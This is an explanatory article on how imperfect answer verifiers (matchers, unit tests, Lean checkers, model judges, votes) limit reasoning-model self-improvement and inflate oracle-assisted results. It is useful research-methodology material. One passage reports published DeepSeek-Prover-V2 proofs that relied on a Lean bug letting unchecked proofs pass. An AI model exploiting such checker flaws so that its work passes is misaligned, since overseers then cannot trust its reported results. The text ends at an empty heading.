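# How the quality of an answer verifier limits self-improvement in reasoning models

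## Self-improvement loops and the mistakes verifiers make

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers improve such models partly with the models' own output. The model produces many answers to a question, a verifier judges them, and the accepted ones either go to the user or are used for further training. The verifier may be a short program that compares an answer with a key, a set of software tests, a checker of formal proofs, another language model, or a vote among the answers themselves. Nothing else in the loop separates right answers from wrong ones, so the verifier's mistakes limit how much the model can improve.

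### One question, eight answers

Suppose a language model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. It picks each next word partly at random, so its worked solutions can differ. Five end in the correct answer, 408, two in 398 and one in 418. The verifier, a second language model, reads the working in each solution. It accepts four of the five correct solutions but rejects the fifth, which reaches 408 by an unusual route. It rejects both solutions that end in 398 but misses a carrying error in the one that ends in 418 and accepts it.

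The five accepted solutions can be used at test time or in training. At test time, when someone is using the finished model, the system returns one of them and the model doesn't change. If the system picks at random, the user gets 408 with probability 4/5, compared with 5/8 for a single unchecked attempt. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce solutions like the accepted ones, including the one that ends in 418. They then repeat the process with new questions.

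The training version goes back to STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues (2022). STaR kept the model's solutions that reached the known answer and trained the model on them. *SmolTulu* (2024), a report on a small language model, credits STaR with pioneering the approach in mathematics.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The standard measures all come from counts like these. The table adds four invented questions to the first one, again with eight answers each.

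| Question | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 + 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 × 15 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 987 × 654 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 7919 × 6841 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 20 | 6 |

Suppose a model samples 40 answers, 20 of them correct, and a verifier accepts 18 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, is 20/40, or 0.5. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of correct answers accepted, 18/20 or 0.9. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected, 0.1. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, 6/20 or 0.3. Some papers report the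 true negative rate instead, which is the share of wrong answers rejected, 0.7.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which here is 18/24, or 0.75. It depends on the questions as well as the verifier. If a verifier with the same two error rates checks 100 answers of which only 10 are correct, it will accept 9 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.25.

The remaining measures are calculated per question rather than per answer. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The model found a correct answer to four of the five questions within eight attempts, so coverage is 0.8. Selected accuracy is the share of questions on which the verifier picks a correct answer. If it picks at random from the answers it accepts, the chances of success on the five questions are 4/5, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average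 0.56. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes the same average with 64 answers per question, but uses the model's ordinary pass rate when a verifier rejects every answer. In the table, the verifier raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.56. The selection gap, which is coverage minus selected accuracy, is 0.24.

An oracle verifier would close that gap. It checks each answer against the ground truth, and researchers treat it as error-free. In the example, it would accept all 20 correct answers and no others, so selected accuracy would equal coverage. A reference-free verifier judges an answer without access to the true one. People who ask a model a new question have to rely on this kind of verifier because they don't already have the true answer.

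### Turning verdicts into rewards

Much current training of reasoning models uses the verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice scored answers with a reward model, a network that learns to imitate human preferences. RLVR instead uses an automatic check, typically answer matching, and gives each sampled answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Tulu 3* describes the method as a simplified form of older bootstrapping schemes such as STaR.

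Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer's raw reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as its value relative to other answers from the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

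For 17 × 24, the verifier accepts five of eight answers. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. An oracle would also accept five, giving the same two advantages, but here training discourages one correct answer that the verifier rejected and encourages one wrong answer that it accepted. On 9 + 16, every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On the hardest question, 7919 × 6841, all eight answers are wrong. An oracle would give them all a reward of 0, and the group would have no effect. The imperfect verifier accepts three of them, and each gets an advantage of about +1.29.

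### What each kind of verifier needs, and how it errs

Verifiers differ in what they require and in the direction of their typical mistake.

| Verifier | What it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The true answer, and rules for equivalent forms | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Test inputs with their expected results | Accepts wrong programs that no test exposes |
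| Formal proof checker | A statement and a proof in a formal language | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Language-model judge | The question and the answer, sometimes also the true answer | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
| Majority vote | Several answers to the same question | Accepts the model's commonest error |

Families of verifiers tend to err in particular directions, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier actually tests and who built it than on its family.

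**Answer matching.** Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matching programs on a strong open reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. Precision was at least 0.99 on every set. Recall averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 for the three programs, so they rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of 12/36 being marked wrong when the key is 1/3.

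Recall falls as answers become more varied. Huang and colleagues measured recall of 0.78 for the weakest program on the hardest of the four sets, and the three programs' recall was only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which a popular matcher and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't give an overall error rate for either.

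Many verifier mistakes have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and tested whether four matcher configurations still accepted them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of all pairs of answer and rewrite. Under that library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Models do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions as the test, so the acceptance rates show how brittle the matchers are but don't measure the share of rewards lost in practice. Xin also found a systematic false positive. One configuration compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every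 answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer below that.

The answer key can also be wrong, so an oracle verifier is free of error only by assumption. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on single reasoning steps. In one study that tried to build a set of false labels from a model's wrong answers, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were in fact correct, because the key was incomplete or the matching had failed.

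**Unit tests.** A test suite checks a program only on chosen inputs, so it passes any wrong program that gives the expected outputs on those inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9% when researchers enlarged HumanEval's tests 80-fold. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points to training pipelines that use the fraction of tests passed on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, as the reward without checking whether the tests are adequate. The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that an extended suite rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, and the extended suite had rejected the rest by mistake. Tests can also reject correct programs. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

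**Formal proof checkers.** Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step and certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports many such mismatches. In one textbook exercise, the translation dropped the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. In other cases, subtraction on natural numbers changed the meaning without warning, because Lean replaces negative results with zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One source problem was wrong even before translation, with two variables swapped in the claimed solution.

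Automatic checks of five benchmarks and their circulating variants raised 4,833 findings. This total includes duplicates and unconfirmed warnings, but about 400 findings come with a machine-checked certificate that the statement is unprovable or empty. Such faults can make a model look better or worse than it is. Errors can also come from the software around the kernel. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug.

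A language-model judge can check answers without a formal statement or an answer key, so it is the most widely applicable verifier, but it also accepts more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Cai and colleagues for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which one judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based matcher in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

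Newer models show the same bias toward accepting proofs on harder material. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 university- and doctoral-level proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones. All eleven recognised valid proofs more often than they caught invalid ones. Kong and colleagues deliberately removed proofs that were easy to judge, so a judge would presumably do better on a model's everyday output. But a judge may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When GPT-5.5 also had to locate and explain the error, its success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

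A judge's error rates also depend on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model being judged. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as judges without an answer key and found that they recognised correct answers less reliably on harder problems. In the figures Gupta and Joshi quote from that work, the share of correct answers that judges rejected rose from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49% in the hardest. Stronger models' errors were also harder to spot, and the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model being judged improved. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception to the tendency to accept wrong answers, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of them and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

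A **majority vote** uses only the model's own answers, accepting the most common final answer and rejecting the others. In the first example, 408 wins with five votes out of eight. When the most common answer is wrong, the vote makes both mistakes, accepting every copy of that answer and rejecting any correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on about 26% of the MATH-500 questions and on 73% of those from AIME 2024, a harder competition for American high-school students.

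## Why results with an oracle verifier overstate what a model can do alone

Many claims of self-improvement rest on the argument that a model improved itself because it produced every attempt in a loop of answering and revising, and its accuracy rose during the loop.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because the argument leaves out how the stopping point and the counted attempt were chosen. If a program compares each attempt with the answer key and stops at the first match, the key determines both, and the higher accuracy comes from the model and the key together. The conclusion follows only if the loop was closed, meaning that every label, reward and piece of feedback came from the model itself.

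### What an oracle adds to guessing

A program that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time. If it makes sixteen independent guesses, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.75^16, or about 0.01, so an oracle that checks them finds a correct one 99% of the time. Every guess comes from the program, and measured accuracy rises from 25% to 99%, but the program is no better at the questions than before. Without the oracle, it has to submit one of its sixteen guesses, and whichever it submits has a 25% chance of being right.

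With real models too, coverage can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has a pass@1 of 28.3% on GPQA, barely above chance, but a coverage of 95.2% with 100 samples per question. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B has a pass@1 of 42.9% but a coverage of only 81.0%. Random guessing with 100 tries per question would beat both, with a coverage of practically 100%. The larger model probably has lower coverage because its attempts agree with each other more, even when they are wrong, and so reach fewer of the four options.

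Coverage gives a model credit for questions it rarely gets right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a question it gets right one time in fifty, 100 attempts give 87%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance above zero. On a four-option test that is nearly all of them, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage results. Coverage also can't stand in for ordinary accuracy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that pass@1 and coverage at many samples can move in opposite directions, and reports both.

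Open-ended questions are much harder to guess correctly by luck, but coverage still exceeds the accuracy a system can achieve. The table compares GPQA with MATH-500, using figures from Lee and colleagues for 100 answers per question. Their method, FUSE, combines the scores of many verifiers, here up to 33 other models, without labels.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Selected by FUSE | Coverage | Selection gap with FUSE |
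|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 30.5 | 40.5 | 95.2 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9 | 47.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 14.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 49.9 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 99.2 | 15.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama 70B | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 | 5.8 |

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference in the last column the generation-verification gap, a name other researchers use for a different quantity. They note that coverage doesn't depend on the verifier. Reporting coverage as a paper's result therefore in effect assumes an oracle.

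### The same loop with and without the true answers

The classic demonstration concerns self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and tries again. Papers on two influential methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains from it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first reproduced the gains. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K (school-level word problems), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and HotpotQA (factual questions that combine several pieces of information). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again in light of the review, for at most two rounds of correction. As in the earlier work, the researchers used the true answers to decide when to stop. They then repeated the two rounds without using the true answers for this purpose.

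| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the true answer | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In all six rows, the score rose with the labels and fell without them. Some of the differences are small, and the GPT-4 runs used only 100 or 200 questions per benchmark.

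An oracle verifier can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain by stopping the model from revising correct answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of correct answers that revision breaks. One round of revision changes accuracy by (1 − a)f − ab. With the oracle, b is zero, so accuracy can't fall, however poor the model's reviews are. Suppose a model starts at 75% accuracy, and revision fixes 10% of its wrong answers and, without the oracle, breaks 5% of its correct ones. One round then raises accuracy to 77.5% with the oracle and lowers it to 73.75% without it.

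In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 kept most of its GSM8K answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. One problem was to calculate how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model first gave the correct answer, $75, but when reviewing it, wrongly identified a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50.

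Huang and colleagues also compared the oracle-stopped loop with random guessing on CommonSenseQA. They kept the model's first answer and replaced each correction with a random pick from the options not yet tried, again stopping at the true answer. After two rounds, guessing reached 87.9% for GPT-3.5, against 89.7% for the model's own corrections. For GPT-4, guessing did better, with 91.0% against 85.5%. After four rounds, guessing always reaches 100% because it has run out of wrong options.

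In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in other studies. RCI used the true answers to decide when to stop, and Reflexion, in its question-answering experiment, told the model whether its answer matched the true one. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study up to then had shown a prompted model correcting itself using its own feedback on general tasks under fair conditions.

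Models have improved since, and the best recent comparison is less one-sided. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their solutions one step at a time. When a verifier rejected the final answer, the model named the first faulty step, the program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The verifier was either an oracle or the model itself, which wrote checking questions about its solution, answered them separately and then judged the solution. In one version without the oracle, the model was also shown its own written criticism when it tried again. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all 540 questions from six benchmarks.

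| Model | Oracle verdicts | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +30.6 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +15.0 | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +14.6 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +18.5 | +12.0 | +22.2 |

The first two columns of results are the closest to a clean test, because they use the same correction procedure with verdicts from different sources. Without the oracle, Llama 8B's gain shrinks to a twentieth of its size. On GPQA alone, the model went from 21% to 67% with the oracle, and from 18% to 17% in the unaided loop with written criticism. GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, keeps about two thirds of its gain. It is also a better judge of its own answers, flagging 85% of its wrong first answers and accepting 96% of its correct ones. Llama 8B accepted only 68% of its correct answers, and Qwen 32B flagged only 46% of its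 wrong ones. How much an oracle overstates a model's ability therefore depends heavily on the model and can't be determined from the oracle result alone.

In another unaided version of the loop, which used a simpler self-check, Samanta and colleagues found that the models fixed 10.8% of their wrong answers and broke 3.9% of their correct ones. By the formula, a model with those rates improves only if it starts below about 73% accuracy. This threshold is only illustrative because the figures pool eight very different models, but it shows how a loop can lower the score of a model that is usually right, even if it fixes a larger share of wrong answers than it breaks of correct ones.

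### Picking one answer out of eight

A model can also sample several answers and choose among them without revising any. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested this on 86 AIME problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so eight random guesses would include the correct answer less than 1% of the time, and matching an answer to the key leaves little room for error.

GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight samples on 54.7% of the problems, but when it chose by its own judgement it picked a correct one on only 41.9%. That is a selection gap of 12.8 points, or 11 of the 86 problems. Jain also reports how much of the available improvement the model captured:

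share of headroom recovered = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

The result was 36% for GPT-5.4-mini, which implies a pass@1 of roughly 35%, and 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. Self-selection beat taking a single answer by about 7 points, whereas an oracle would have suggested a 20-point gain.

Jain calls the gap a structural ceiling on self-improvement and says it widens as models get better at generating answers. The evidence that it widens comes from only two models, of which the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap. Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern on both GPQA and MATH-500, where the 70B model had the smaller gap, although other models did the selecting. Jain's evidence on outside verifiers is also limited. A stronger verifier from the other model family raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, but on 86 problems that means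 three problems gained and two lost. The gap of 11 problems is better supported, though it was measured on two models with one way of asking them to choose, and newer models may well choose better.

### Less visible uses of the true answers

An oracle in the stopping rule is easy to spot if a reader knows to look for it. The true answers can also influence an experiment's design, even when the loop runs without them.

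An evaluation can overstate what a model can do alone by dropping the questions that no sample solved. Lee and colleagues did this when they tested FUSE on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. They kept 649 questions on which at least one of 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro was correct, to make the comparison between selection methods meaningful. The choice is reasonable for that purpose, because every method scores zero on the dropped questions, but it raises all the absolute scores and makes coverage 100% by construction. If 60 of 100 questions have a correct sample and a verifier picks correctly on 33, its accuracy is 55% on the questions kept and 33% on the full set. The filter also removes exactly the questions on which any answer the verifier accepts must be wrong, so the verifier looks safer than it would be in use.

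Prompts can carry the same kind of information. Huang and colleagues concede that someone could probably find a self-correction prompt that raises scores on a given benchmark, but they object that the search relies on labelled examples or human feedback, so a success would no longer show that the model corrects itself unaided. The same search could also have improved the prompt for the first answer, so tuning only the self-correction prompt makes the extra step look more useful than it is.

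Thresholds and weights matter most when several verifiers work together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 models as verifiers and found that weighting them by reliability could raise selected accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but they derived those weights from the true labels of the answers under test. With weights fitted on only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. Even reporting the best single verifier in a pool requires labels to identify it, so the figure reflects a choice that a user without labels could not have made.

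Training also lets a developer choose which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, to report. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a developer tests each on 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average about 59%. Real checkpoints of one model get many of the same questions wrong, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always favours the method under test unless the checkpoints of competing methods are chosen the same way.

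Researchers who train image classifiers on unreliable labels have long had to deal with this problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that reporting the best test accuracy over a training run requires access to the test set, and also reports the accuracy of the checkpoint that a noisy validation set would have chosen. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) is a subtler case. It evaluates rules for deciding when to stop training without clean labels, but it used clean labels to pick the best of 16 such rules. It discloses this and notes that the choice may favour the selected rule. Language-model researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a checkpoint without using the benchmarks, as *PragReST* (2026) did. It used the model itself to generate a separate set of questions,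 scored every checkpoint on them with the same automatic judge that supplied the training reward, and reported the checkpoint that scored highest.

Finally, the true answers may have been used in training, before the experiment starts. STaR kept only solutions that reached the known answer, and some verifiers are trained on reference solutions. A model trained this way may need no labels when someone uses it, and its test results can be accurate. But those results exaggerate how far the model improved without outside answers, and so how likely the method is to work in a field where nobody has the answers. Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers to report how many annotations their training used, and found that many methods that train a model to give feedback needed more than 100,000 examples.

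### What an oracle result does establish

Oracle experiments are still useful because, for a fixed set of answers, coverage is an upper bound on the accuracy any verifier can achieve by picking one of them. If coverage is low, a better verifier won't help much, and the effort should go into generating better answers. Better verification could help when coverage is high but the accuracy of the selected answers is low, as with Llama 8B on MATH-500 when a majority vote selects the answer.

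However, this bound applies only when the verifier does nothing more than accept or reject answers. In the experiments by Samanta and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B gained 22.2 points when it received its own written criticism without the oracle, but 18.5 points when it received only the oracle's verdicts. This is consistent with the bound because the criticism changed which new answers the model produced. The 18.5-point gain was therefore not the most that self-correction could give this model. An oracle that also passed on the same criticism might have produced a larger gain than either.

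An oracle can also isolate one component of a system. Samanta and colleagues openly used theirs this way, to test whether a model that has been told its answer is wrong can find the mistake. This is hard to study if the model keeps misjudging its answers. A retry was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when it started from error-free steps as when it still contained the first mistake. They located that mistake by agreement among three Claude models, so their reference for where it occurs is imperfect.

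Even when two methods use the same oracle, the comparison between them can still be distorted. One experiment compared the step-by-step method with one in which the model has to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary solution. With the quoting method, 26.9% of attempts to locate an error failed and used up a turn, compared with 0.8% for the step-by-step method. On questions that took more than one correction, the step-by-step method averaged 9.3 iterations and the quoting method 7.2. With an oracle verifier, extra attempts raise the score even if each is no better than the last, so part of the step-by-step method's advantage may come from the number of tries.

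Oracle results are easiest to defend on tasks where a reliable checker will also be available in use. A programmer with a thorough test suite can run every candidate program, and a mathematician who works in Lean can check every candidate proof. In these cases, the oracle-assisted score is the system's actual performance, apart from the checker faults already described. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B can match GPT-4o on both MiniF2F and MATH-500 if it has a perfect verifier. MiniF2F is a set of formal problems, so Lean can check the answers. MATH-500 asks for ordinary written answers, and the perfect verifier is the answer key, so nobody can deploy that system on new questions.

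### Controls for a fair comparison

The most important control is a second run that gets its verdicts without using labels and is otherwise identical to the first. The settings should be fixed before anyone looks at the test answers. The first attempt also needs as good a prompt as the later ones. Huang and colleagues found a published task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback clearly said that it had to use them all. When they added this requirement to the first prompt, the model's first answers beat the published self-corrected results, and self-correction then made them worse.

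The competing methods also need equal compute. Two rounds of self-correction take five calls to the model, so they should be compared with five answers rather than one. Kamoi and colleagues require any claim that self-correction beats other methods to include a strong baseline that uses comparable compute. *Self-Harmony* (2025) describes a training method that samples answers to both the original question and a reworded version. It also gives every competing method the same total number of samples, and its own method uses no true labels at any stage of training.

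A majority vote is the obvious use for those extra samples, since it needs neither labels nor a separate judge. Huang and colleagues found that debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, did no better than a vote over the same number of responses. In data from Samanta and colleagues covering six benchmarks, a vote over ten answers raised Llama 8B's accuracy by 15.4 points. The unaided loop raised it by 1.5, despite generating more text than ten answers would need. The vote also did better for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, by about 2 points each. The votes and loops were separate runs with different first answers, so the small differences are uncertain, but self-correction gave none of the three models a benefit that voting couldn't match.

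GPT-OSS 120B is an exception, gaining 5.0 points from the vote and 22.2 from the loop with written criticism. However, the loop used about twice as much text as ten answers, and the first attempts were unusually short because the researchers had the model write its solutions without its usual separate reasoning phase. Comparing the loop with a single longer attempt that includes this phase would show how much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes rather than thinking for longer.

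Any test with few possible answers also needs a guessing baseline with the same number of tries and the same stopping rule. With the oracle, Llama 8B rose from 21% to 67% on GPQA. A program that started from the same first answers and guessed randomly among the four options after each rejection would have reached about 96% after ten tries.

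## How a verifier's error rates cap the gain from choosing among answers

For any one question, the model's own accuracy and the verifier's true and false positive rates determine how much accuracy the system loses to the verifier's mistakes. They also determine when drawing more samples stops helping.

### How often an accepted answer is correct

Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is correct, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The model produces a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability p × TPR, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability (1 − p) × FPR. By Bayes' rule, the precision of accepted answers is

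precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The table applies this to the verifier from the five arithmetic questions, which has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The last column gives the share of all answers, right and wrong, that the verifier classifies correctly.

| Model's accuracy p | Precision of accepted answers | Verifier's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
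| 0.1 | 25% | 72% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Acceptance multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Here the multiplier is 3, so odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, even odds become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become only 1 to 3. Accepted answers are right more often than wrong only if TPR/FPR exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. A second check multiplies the odds by 3 again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

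Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this collapse on hard problems, because most answers there are wrong and rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct judgment. At p = 0.1, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate but useless. Two verifiers can also have the same accuracy on a balanced test but perform very differently on hard problems. A verifier with a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.05 is 80% accurate when half the answers are correct, the same as the verifier in the table. At p = 0.1, 59% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 25% for the verifier in the table.

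The example keeps the error rates fixed, but real judges also get worse at recognising correct answers as problems get harder. Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in how often judges caught wrong answers as difficulty increased, so better detection of wrong answers doesn't offset that loss. If the TPR in the example fell to 0.5 on the hardest problems, precision at p = 0.1 would drop from 25% to 16%.

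### Why sampling longer stops helping

Suppose a program samples answers until the verifier accepts one. Each sample ends the search with a correct answer with probability a = p × TPR, and with an answer of either kind with probability s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Otherwise the search continues exactly as before. If the samples are independent and the program stops after at most N of them, it returns a correct answer with probability

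success after N samples = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and a version for several models. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first, a/s, is the precision and doesn't depend on N. With the verifier above and p = 0.1, the program succeeds 9% of the time with one sample, 22% with five and 24.7% with ten, but never more than 25% however many samples it draws. Coverage rises to 65% with ten samples and almost 100% with a hundred.

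The next table varies the two error rates, keeping p at 0.1.

| TPR | FPR | Ceiling on success | Average samples until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 14% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 77% | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 11.1 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100% | 22.2 |

If a verifier has no false positives, halving the share of correct answers it accepts doubles the number of samples needed but has no other effect. If it does have false positives, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the ratio of the true positive rate (TPR) to the false positive rate (FPR). But eliminating false negatives gains only two points here, since the TPR can't exceed 1. The FPR can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, so most of the possible improvement comes from lowering it.

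Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured this asymmetry on sets of hard mathematics and programming problems, where models succeeded on 1% to 9% of attempts. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem. One strategy used a related model's past results to choose which problem to try next. With an error-free verifier, it solved up to 14 percentage points more problems than trying the unsolved ones in turn. This advantage shrank by at most 0.2 points when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers. It fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer to it, so if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, a problem that the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of leaving within 16 attempts.

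False positives have little effect when there are few samples. Iyengar shows that they can lower the success rate by at most N times the average false positive rate, where N is the number of samples. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten samples therefore lose at most one percentage point compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. By a thousand samples the bound no longer guarantees anything, and a verifier that looked almost perfect in a small trial can still limit the success rate to a low level.

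Questions of unequal difficulty lower the ceiling further. If a model has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.1 on the other half, accuracy pooled over all sampled answers is 50%, and the verifier's precision is 75%. But when a user wants one answer per question, unlimited sampling raises accuracy to 96% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, an average of 61%. The pooled precision is higher than this average because the easy questions supply most of the accepted answers.

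### Weak models resampled against unit tests

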